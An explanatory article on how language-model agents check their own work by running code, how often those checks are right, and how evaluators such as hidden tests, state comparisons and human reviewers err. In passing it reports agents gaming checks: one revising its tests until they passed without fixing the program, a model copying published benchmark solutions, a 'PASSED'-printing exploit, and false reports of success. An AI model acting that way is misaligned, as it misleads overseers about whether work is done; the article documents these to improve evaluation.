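# How language-model agents check their own work by running code, and how often they are right about it

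## How an agent checks its work by running code

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can write a program but cannot run one on its own. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with software that can run programs. The model writes a command, the software runs it, and the model reads whatever the command prints. Agents now fix bugs in software, configure servers, derive formulas in physics and complete mathematical proofs.

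People who give such work to an agent rarely follow every step, so it matters whether the agent can tell if its work is correct before it stops. Agents usually check by running more code. For example, an agent may write a test for a function it has written, or query a database it has filled to see what the database contains. A self-check is an action an agent takes to find out whether its own work is correct. Self-checks miss some errors and sometimes report errors that do not exist, and an agent can misread the results. To measure how often this happens, researchers compare the agent's judgment with that of an evaluator, an independent procedure outside the agent's control that determines whether the work is correct.

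### The loop and the software around it

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own computer. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model returns a message without requesting another tool call.

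That stopping rule doesn't depend on whether the work is correct. A message announcing that the new file is in place ends the turn, and the work is then complete, as Bolin puts it, "from the agent's perspective". A model can only take in so much text at once, so when the record of a run grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. Late in a long task, the model may therefore be working from a summary of its earlier checks instead of their actual output.

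The software around the model is called the scaffold or, by many authors, the harness. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, count among its parts the tools, the sandboxes (closed-off places to run code), the memory and the limits on what the agent may do. Scaffolds differ in how strongly they push a model to check its work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten models in Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model a command line and little else. Its basic prompt does not tell the model to test anything before finishing, so any checks in those runs were unprompted. Another scaffold might require tests, so any figure for how well an agent checks itself describes a particular model in a particular scaffold.

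A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every action the agent took and every result it saw. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the computer, the files or the database when the attempt ends.

### One task from instruction to "done"

Luo and colleagues illustrate a self-check with a small invented task. The agent must write a script named wait-for-postgres.sh for a web service that may start faster than the PostgreSQL database it needs. The script should try the database once a second, at the address in the DATABASE_URL setting. When the database responds, the script should print a success message and run whatever command the user supplied.

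The agent first reads the existing startup code, which passes the whole address to a standard database library. It then writes the script, including its own small parser, which splits the address into a host, a port and a database name. This script is the candidate solution, meaning the first complete solution in a trajectory, before any later repair.

Before finishing, the agent tests the script with an address that includes the host and port. It gets an error that the database "db:5432" does not exist. Since db is the host and 5432 is the port, the parser has put both where the database name belongs. The agent stops parsing the address by hand, revises the script and checks it again, first for syntax and then in a short test with the database down and up. The script repeats its waiting message when the database is down, and shows the success message and runs the test command when it is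 up. The agent then reports that the task is complete.

The probe found the fault because of the address the agent happened to choose. A simpler address might well have passed and left the fault in place. The final report also covers only what the agent tried. In the example, the agent never tests a password with an @ sign, which is a common way to break code that reads such addresses.

Methods that let a model revise its answer after seeing what its code does go back to 2023. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had models write programs for mathematics problems, ran the programs, and fed the error messages and results back for up to four rounds of correction. On a set of school word problems, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 70.1% to 72.2%, while the same procedure without the interpreter's output lowered it to 68.3%. The interpreter mattered less for ChatGPT,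 which gained 5.7 points with it and 4.5 without. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) added a step in which the model explains its code in plain language before judging it, and improved accuracy by up to 12% on tasks that came with tests. In one of their benchmarks, the model saw only one of the three tests for each problem, so even after a pass it had to judge whether the program was right. In both methods the researchers' procedure fixed when the code would run, whereas in a present-day agent the model usually decides that and often writes the test too.

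### Kinds of self-check

In classifying 2,669 trajectories, Luo and colleagues counted an action as a self-check only if it gave the agent outside evidence about at least one requirement of the task. A remark that the code looks correct does not qualify, nor does a command the agent runs only to explore its environment. Narrow checks qualify, so listing a folder to see that a file exists is a self-check, but only of the file's existence.

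Many software projects contain tests that people wrote, and an agent can run those. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests reflect what the developers intended. But they predate the agent's change, so they may not cover the new behaviour.

An agent can write its own tests to fill that gap. The core of a test is the assertion, a line that raises an error unless some condition holds. Chen and colleagues sorted the assertions that five models wrote while fixing real Python projects. Some only checked that a value existed or had the right type (`assert x is not None`). Others checked a property, such as whether a table contained a certain key, or a range, such as whether a score lay between 0 and 1. Between 51.5% and 59.7% of each model's assertions checked for an exact value, as in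 `assert output == expected_output`. The expected value comes from the same model that wrote the code, so if the model has misunderstood the task, the test can steer the agent away from a correct solution.

A test file doesn't have to contain assertions. It can use `print(result)` to display a value, which the model must then judge to be right or wrong. For all five models, printed values outnumbered assertions. Printing makes sense while an agent is still working out what a program does, but it means that much of the checking depends on the model reading the output correctly, and no error message appears if it misreads.

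The simplest kind of check is reading back the result of an action. After writing a file, the agent displays it; after changing a database, it runs a query; and after starting a server, it sends a request. This catches steps that failed silently, but it can confirm only the properties the agent thinks to look at.

When the work is a formula, the agent can compare it with a trusted calculation at selected inputs. Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026), in *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, gave agents a problem about the scattering of water waves. A program supplied the exact answer for any permitted set of wave frequencies, and the agents had to find one formula that gave every answer. The answer follows different polynomials in different regions, much as |x − y| equals x − y on one side of the line x = y and y − x on the other. The true formula has one term for every subset of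 certain waves, and a term drops out when the squared frequencies in its subset add up to more than a threshold. In the region where only one term survives, the formula reduces to a short product. An agent that proposes this product and tests it only there will see exact agreement every time. Fifteen of 18 runs found a formula that was correct in at least one region, but only four found the complete one. The other 11 stopped before they had both combined the regional formulas and tested the result in new regions.

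A proof checker leaves far less room for this. It is a program that accepts a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows by fixed rules. Luo and colleagues reproduce a run in which the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n for the checker Coq. At one point the agent had to show S(m) = S(m + 0), where S means "plus one", and could use the fact that m = m + 0. It first replaced every m with m + 0, which gave S(m + 0) on the left and S(m + 0 + 0) on the right. This was no progress, and Coq rejected the file and reported the line where the error occurred. The agent then stripped the S from both sides, which left exactly the fact it already had, and the file compiled. Coq guarantees that the proof establishes the theorem as written, but somebody still has to judge whether that theorem is the one the user wanted.

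### Code that computes and code that checks

Most of the code an agent runs does the task rather than checking the result. A program that calculates an integral produces an answer, but running without a crash is weak evidence that the answer is right. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made this distinction early, in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*. The GPT-4 system of that year already repaired code that failed or gave implausible output, but these repairs did not test the final answer. They therefore asked the model to write additional code to verify the answer, with a result of true, false or uncertain. After "false" the model tried again, and after "uncertain" it submitted the answer anyway. Combined with a vote over several attempts, weighted by those results, the method raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 69.7% to 84.3%.

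Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. Solving x³ − 2x² − 9 = 0 takes some work, but it is easy to substitute x = 3 and see that 27 − 18 − 9 = 0. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) includes a prompt that steers agents toward small checks of this sort: substituting an answer back, comparing coefficients, or looking at the remainder of a division. A small check usually covers less than the full claim. Substitution shows that 3 is a solution, but not whether there are others.

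In a longer example, from particle physics, the agent in *Agentic Diagrammatica* (2026) generated 19 formulas for the decay of one particle into two, then validated them in a separate round. It compared six pairs of formulas across two mathematical conventions and found differences of exactly zero, worked out 17 special cases such as massless particles, and compared five results with rough estimates of their size. The checks were careful, but both conventions went through the same code generator, so an error common to both could cancel in the comparison. The rough estimates are less precise but rely on different reasoning, so they might catch an error that the comparison misses.

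The first run of a finished program may both produce the requested output and reveal a fault, so doing the task and checking it can be hard to separate. Luo and colleagues count a run of the finished program as a self-check, but exclude debugging done before a complete candidate program exists.

### Three verdicts on the same work

When an agent tests a script it has written, the test returns a result and the agent draws a conclusion. An evaluator, if there is one, makes a separate finding. People easily confuse the three because they all agree when a run goes smoothly.

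Luo and colleagues record each check's result as error, no error or unresolved. A check is unresolved if, for example, it times out or fails because an unrelated tool is missing. Perceived correctness is what the agent believes or says about its work, as shown by its messages and by whether it stops or keeps editing. Verified correctness is the evaluator's verdict. In the Coq run, the check returned an error on the first proof, and the agent accepted that the proof was wrong. The researchers later ran the official evaluator on a reconstruction of that moment, and it also rejected the proof. After the repair, the verdicts from all three were favourable.

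A check can expose an error that the agent misses, as when an agent prints a file that plainly violates the instruction and continues as if nothing were wrong. Luo and colleagues count such a case as "error" because they classify the output and not the agent's reaction to it. Their detected errors are therefore those that the output showed, whether or not the agent noticed them.

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), agents wrote programs for finite element analysis, the standard method for calculating how a structure deforms under load. In several cases, the agent's own tests and the benchmark's checks gave different results. One agent's program passed its own tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. Another agent revised its tests until they passed without changing the program, which then failed three of five checks. In 11 cases, the assertions in the agents'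 tests were so permissive that they could hardly have caught a meaningful numerical error.

The disagreement that matters most to a user is between the agent and the evaluator. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A false success is a case where the agent says the task is done but the evaluator finds that it is not. Evaluators can also be wrong, but the measures below treat their findings as correct.

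### How to measure a self-check

In a hypothetical example, an agent checks 100 candidate solutions, of which 40 are right and 60 are wrong. Every check returns a usable result.

| | Check reports an error | Check passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution is right | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Solution is wrong | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong solutions in which the check exposes an error:

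$$\Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{wrong}) = 36/60 = 60\%$$

The precision of error signals is the share of reported errors that are real, in the sense that the solution is in fact wrong:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{error}) = 36/40 = 90\%$$

Pass reliability is the share of passed solutions that are in fact right:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = 36/60 = 60\%$$

The detection rate and pass reliability are equal here only by coincidence, since the first is calculated from the row of wrong solutions and the second from the column of passes. The detection rate in this made-up example is close to the 61% average that Luo and colleagues measured.

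Pass reliability depends on the quality of the work as well as on the check. Write *a* for the share of solutions that are right, *d* for the detection rate and *c* for the share of right solutions that pass, which is 36/40, or 90%, in the table. With no unresolved checks,

$$\text{pass reliability} = \frac{c\,a}{c\,a + (1-d)(1-a)}$$

If the check stays the same but 80 of the 100 solutions are correct, the share of passing solutions that are correct rises to 90%. If only 10 are correct, that share falls to 20%. A strong agent's passes can therefore deserve more trust than a weak agent's even when its checks are no better, and a test routine that works well on easy tasks can mislead on hard ones.

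After detecting an error, the agent still has to repair it. The repair success rate is the share of detected errors that end in a correct final solution. Suppose the agent repairs 18 of the 36 wrong solutions it caught, breaks one of the four correct solutions that the check flagged by mistake, and leaves the rest unchanged. It then has 40 + 18 − 1 = 57 correct solutions, for a final accuracy of 57%. If the agent reports all 100 tasks as done, 43 of those reports are false successes.

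A false success rate can be a share of the agent's reports of success or a share of the tasks it failed. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, fails 43, and admits failure on 10 of those 43. It reports the other 90 as done, and 33 of those reports, or 37%, are false. Those 33 are also 77% of the 43 tasks it failed. Both rates are valid, so a false success rate means little unless the reader knows which one it is.

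An agent can also state a probability that its solution is right. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the observed rates of success. Suppose an agent states 0.9 for each of the 60 passed solutions and 36 of them are right. Its success rate is 60%, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If it states 0.1 for each of the 40 flagged solutions and four of them are right, its confidence exactly matches its 10% success rate on that group.

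Expected calibration error sorts the solutions into groups with similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{confidence}_b - \text{success rate}_b\,\bigr|$$

The calibration error here is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18, where zero is perfect. When an agent states many different probabilities, the error depends somewhat on how they are grouped.

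The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between each stated probability *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The agent in the example scores 0.234, barely better than the 0.24 of an agent that ignores its checks and states 0.4 every time. The difference is small because squaring the errors puts a heavy penalty on the 24 wrong solutions to which the agent gave 0.9.

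Discrimination is whether right solutions receive higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right solution has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example, the right solution has 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 in 54% of such pairs, and the two tie in 42%, so AUROC is 0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

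Calibration and discrimination can change independently. If the agent lowers its 0.9 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, its calibration error drops to zero and its Brier score to 0.18, but its AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order of the solutions is the same. The agent that states 0.4 for all hundred solutions also has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help in deciding which solutions to recheck.

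## How correctness is established independently of the agent

Evaluators can pass work that is wrong, called a false acceptance, or fail work that is right, called a false rejection. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, call a benchmark task valid only if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Few evaluators meet that standard. The mistakes an evaluator makes depend on whether it runs hidden tests, inspects the final state of a database, measures a finished object or asks a person.

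### Hidden tests

Most research on coding agents relies on tests that the agent never sees. SWE-bench, the benchmark that set the pattern, uses problem reports, called issues, that developers of open-source Python projects have already resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The agent receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and returns a set of code changes, called a patch. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Those in the second, the regression tests, passed before and should still pass. The patch counts as a success only if every test passes.

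Benchmark builders usually run these tests on only two versions of the code, the unfixed code and the developer's fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that a task enters a collection if the unfixed code fails and the fix passes. Nobody has checked how the tests handle any other patch. Researchers in program repair therefore call a patch that passes its tests "plausible", and Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, treat "correct" as a broader claim that needs further evidence.

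A wrong patch can pass the hidden tests, as a task from the web framework Django shows. The task requires a database password to be sent to another program through an environment variable, which has to be a string. The developer's fix converts the password to a string first. The hidden test uses only the password "secret", which is already a string, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

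*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for quality. A language model first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests did not reach. It then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed edge cases.

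On 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests wrongly required details specific to the developer's fix, and the researchers corrected them before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding those 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15%. An earlier project that also added tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the number of wrong patches found depends heavily on how thoroughly they are tested.

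SWE-bench also skips some of the projects' existing tests, because it runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that this noticeably inflates scores. It also found that some patches were wrong even though they passed all the developers' tests. Of those that were certainly wrong, 36.4% were wrong because of faulty additional changes.

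Zhang and colleagues published the newest figures in November 2026, for the training collection SWE-Gym. On the tasks they kept after an audit, a small model produced 1,854 distinct passing patches. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if two language models from different companies both judged it incorrect and a script confirmed that it broke something that had worked before. They counted 26.1% of the passing patches as wrong. Another 37.3% were undetermined, because the two models did not both judge them correct. The rule misses incomplete fixes, so 26.1% may well be too low. But when two of the researchers examined 15 of the patches counted as wrong, without knowing the verdicts, one judged only 10 of them incorrect and the other only 12.

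False rejections are at least as common a problem. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) recounts that engineers screening the original SWE-bench in 2024 flagged 61.1% of the tasks they sampled for tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% for vague descriptions. SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude such tasks. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. The audit covered only these harder tasks, and the flawed ones make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate issues, but the agent sees only one.

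Tests that reject correct solutions are concentrated in hard tasks because they make a task look hard. Zhang and colleagues judged the tests of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found that 55% of the tasks had at least one test that rejects correct fixes. In one sample, 74% of the tasks that their small model never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. On one task, adding one sentence to the issue raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

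OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of 731 public tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated review confirmed by researchers found 27.4% broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 34.1%. Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731. In 247 of these, the main defect was in the grading software or its environment. In 141, the tests required something that the instruction never stated, and in 34 the tests were too weak. The team kept a corrected instruction only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a passing solution from the new text alone. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the cleaned set of 642 tasks.

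Repairing a benchmark can raise or lower scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gives average pass rates before and after repairs to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On one programming task the rate rose from 5% to 80%. On a typesetting task it fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, because the evaluator had been passing wrong outputs. A broken installation had left it without a correct answer to compare against.

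A hidden test is independent only if the agent cannot influence the grading. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the same container (a sealed-off computing environment) where the agent had just worked. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without changing the source code, by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". They now copy only the agent's patch into a fresh container and grade it there. They also cut off internet access, after a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the site it had copied from, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

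### Comparison of the final state

In many tasks, the agent changes records instead of code. In τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or orders. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the evaluator compares the final database with the required one, and the agent succeeds only if the two match. The same final database always gets the same verdict, and no personal judgement is involved.

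The comparison does not cover what the agent told the customer, unless the task adds a check for particular words. It is also unreliable when the right action is to change nothing. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking and refuse. This leaves the database unchanged, but an agent that never responds also leaves it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. The word check helps little if the required text is as short as "4", because an agent that recites all the data will include it.

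A researcher can find such gaps by giving the evaluator runs whose correct verdict is already known. *Veritas* (2026) did this for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, using the reference solution, an empty run, two equivalent solutions and several near-misses. The evaluator judged all of them correctly on 89 tasks. On 24 others, all airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an empty run passes the comparison. The equivalent solutions test for false rejections, which happen when two outcomes would satisfy the customer but the benchmark stores only one.

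### Exact measurement of a finished object

When an agent designs a physical part, geometry software can measure the result. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) gives agents written specifications for 13 mechanical parts, such as flanges, washers and brackets, and the agents write code that builds a three-dimensional model of each part. The evaluator then measures the model's dimensions, volume, centre of mass and hole positions, and passes the part if every required property lies within a published tolerance. The 13 tasks have 122 checks in all.

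The measurements are exact, but errors in properties that no check covers go undetected. One agent made a plate 8 mm thick whose four holes were only 5 mm deep. The part passed because the original checks did not measure how deep the holes were. After reviewing their own benchmark, Rodrigues and colleagues added checks for depth, the position of each hole and features on the wrong face, among others, and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed the other way.

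They also looked for false rejections. A mechanical engineer judged 81 parts against the specifications without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The engineer was a co-author but had written neither the specifications nor the checks. The two agreed on 82.7% of the parts. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, about 52% for these parts. Kappa is then (0.827 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

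Ten of the 14 disagreements came from one task, an L-shaped bracket. Its specification gives a 60 × 40 mm base and an 8 mm thick wall. The evaluator counted the wall as part of the 40 mm, while the engineer added it to the 40 mm, which makes the bracket 48 mm deep. Without that task, the two agreed on 93.5% of the parts and kappa was 0.87. In the other four disagreements, the evaluator failed parts that the engineer would have passed.

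Any measurement also needs a tolerance, and a badly chosen one could decide the result. Rodrigues and colleagues halved every tolerance and no verdict changed, so the failures were large errors, such as a missing recess, rather than near-misses. Flaws in the checks can matter more for numerical software. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which has agents rebuild old scientific programs, lists 28 defects in its own evaluators, of which 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances. In one case, renaming a single output field made every check pass, with no change to the calculation.

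### Human review

A person can judge qualities that tests rarely cover, such as whether code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of a project. In August 2025, researchers compared this kind of judgment with hidden tests on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. Without seeing the developers' tests, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

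The researchers then read 15 of the agent's patches and judged whether each could be merged into its project's main code without substantial further work. None could, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems, and three had poor documentation, but only one got the core function wrong. The researchers estimated that each of the four needed 26 minutes of work on average. They mostly agreed with the tests about whether the code worked, but they also judged its tests, formatting and documentation, in projects whose standards are unusually strict.

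A larger comparison in March 2026 included models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 agent patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of those. After an adjustment for that inconsistency, they would still have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the tests. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise.

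### Verifiers for computer-use agents

Computer-use agents operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Some benchmarks grade them with scripts that inspect the final state of the computer. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports that automatically generated scripts of this kind agreed with expert reviewers on 82.5% of 160 runs. Hand-built scripts also make mistakes, including those of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. *VeriCUA* (2026) examined 28 runs that its own verifier had passed but OSWorld's official evaluator had failed, and found that the official evaluator was wrong in about 18 of them.

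A recorded failure may have little to do with the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) first sorts failures into genuine agent errors, false rejections, broken tasks and unclear cases, then looks for the agent's mistake only in the genuine errors. A task is broken if, for example, it is impossible or its stored reference state is out of date.

When a script can't determine whether a run succeeded, a language model often judges it from screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three such verifiers with human labels on two sets of web tasks. The false acceptance rate here is the share of failed runs that the verifier passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of successful runs that it fails.

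| Verifier and model | False acceptances, 140 runs | False rejections, 140 runs | False acceptances, 106 runs | False rejections, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

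With a newer model, the two older verifiers passed fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built, writes a list of criteria for each task and picks out the screenshots relevant to each criterion. It rarely passes a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of the successful ones. WebVoyager also reads the agent's final answer, and a confident but false answer can mislead a judge that reads it.

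The human labels are not fully reliable either. On the second set, human annotators agreed with each other (kappa 0.53 to 0.57) about as well as they agreed with the Universal Verifier. When the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. They may have overlooked real errors at first, though some may have deferred to the verifier.

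*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports much better figures for a judge on a controlled set of applications. People agreed that 475 of 480 runs that the judge had accepted were fully successful, and found 25 full successes among 480 that it had rejected. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table, because they are shares of the judge's verdicts, while the table gives shares of the runs that people had labelled failed or successful.

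### How evaluator errors change the measured gap

In the earlier example, 43 of an agent's 100 reports of success were false. If the evaluator passes ten of the wrong solutions, researchers count only 33, and the agent seems to know its own work better than it does. If the evaluator instead fails ten of the right solutions, they count 53. In general, with *W* wrong and *R* right solutions, a false acceptance rate of α and a false rejection rate of β,

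$$\text{measured false successes} = (1-\alpha)\,W + \beta R$$

The two kinds of error can cancel out in the total. If there are ten of each, the count is again 43, but 20 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. These wrong verdicts distort any measure that pairs the agent's confidence with the verdict on each task.

In the regraded attempts at mechanical parts, agents declared 48 parts finished that were valid but wrong. The added checks caught 17 of these, about a third, which the original, more lenient checks would have missed.

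Lenient tests also distort measures of how reliable self-checks are, especially when the agent and the evaluator overlook the same thing. On the Django task, an agent might well try a string password, as the hidden test does. A patch without the conversion then passes both checks, and researchers record the self-check as correct. If the agent tries a number instead and finds the fault, the unfixed patch still passes the hidden test, so researchers record the correct warning as a false alarm.

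If a specification is ambiguous, a part can pass under one reading and fail under another. In the main results on mechanical parts, 13 of the 31 false successes were L-brackets, and the engineer, who read the specification differently, passed nine of them. An agent that shared the engineer's reading could have measured its bracket correctly and still failed. More checking would not have helped, because the disagreement was about what the specification meant.

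Dan and colleagues also found a hidden software test that rejected answers that followed the instruction. Two agents fell back on a folder's name, as instructed, and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. They repaired the task by adding to the instruction that the program should remove the `.app` ending.

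## How often agents run code to check themselves

Estimates of how often agents check their own work depend on what counts as a check. One model wrote a new test file in about 2% of tasks. Luo and colleagues counted any self-check and found a rate of 99.53% among agents working at a command line. The two figures don't contradict each other, since an agent can check its work thoroughly without creating a test file.

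### Test files in 3,000 attempts to fix bugs

The low figure is from Chen and colleagues, who examined public attempts by six models at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All six models used mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold that gives them only a command line. Its standard prompt has one sentence about testing, "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust", so the models decide whether, when and how to test.

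The researchers' program found test files by searching each trajectory for commands that wrote a complete file. It kept Python files whose names began with `test` or ended in `_test.py` or `tests.py`, and counted each file once per task, however often the agent rewrote it. A test run was any command that passed one of these files to Python or a test runner. This rule is easy to reproduce but misses many checks, since it excludes scripts with names like `check_fix.py`, one-line commands, and runs of the project's existing tests.

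| Model | Issues solved | Attempts with a new test file | Test files per such attempt | Test runs, solved issues | Test runs, unsolved issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 3.5 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | 1.6 | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 5.2 | 7.1 | 9.7 |
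| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The last two columns are averages over attempts with a test file, and GPT-5.2 had too few of those to compare.

The three models that wrote test files most often solved the fewest issues, but this is weak evidence about the value of tests because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing solved and unsolved issues within one model gives slightly better evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 84.9% of the issues it solved and 79.7% of those it didn't, and DeepSeek for 92.3% and 82.5%. Kimi's two shares were almost equal. These differences are small compared with the gap between GPT-5.2 and the other models.

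Agents ran their tests more often on issues they failed to solve (6.45 times on average) than on issues they solved (4.82), probably because hard issues take more rounds of repair, each with another test run. A high number of test runs may therefore reflect the difficulty of the issue as much as the agent's care.

Most models spread their test writing over much of the repair. In successful attempts, agents wrote their first test file 41% of the way through on average and last wrote one at 78%. MiniMax M2 started about a third of the way in and was still writing tests at 86%. Gemini 3 Pro started just past the middle and finished soon afterwards. Some of the early files probably reproduce the reported bug before the agent has fixed anything. That is useful, but it doesn't check a solution.

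Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that printed a value and 8,796 assertions, about five to one, across the five models that wrote enough test files to analyse. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 prints and five assertions on issues it solved. MiniMax M2 averaged 40 prints and 4.7 assertions on issues it didn't solve, compared with 31 and 7.4 on those it did. Between 70% and 78% of each model's prints showed actual content, such as the result of a function. Most of the rest reported an error or whether an operation had succeeded, and a few gave only a length or a shape.

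This makes it hard to count how often the tests found a problem. When a program crashes or an assertion fails, the command returns an error code. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got one in roughly 8% to 12% of their test runs, and the other three models in 21% to 31%. But a missing package also produces an error code, while a file that only prints a wrong value usually finishes without one. These counts also don't show whether the agent noticed the wrong value.

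### Telling agents to write more tests, or fewer

Chen and colleagues then reran four of the models on the same 500 tasks with different instructions. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file that runs. They told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any new test files or scripts, and removed the sentence about edge cases from the prompt.

| Model | New instruction | Attempts with a new test file | Issues solved, of 500 | Input tokens | Output tokens |
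|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4% → 95.6% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0% → 97.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 97.6% → 30.2% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 88.4% → 14.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

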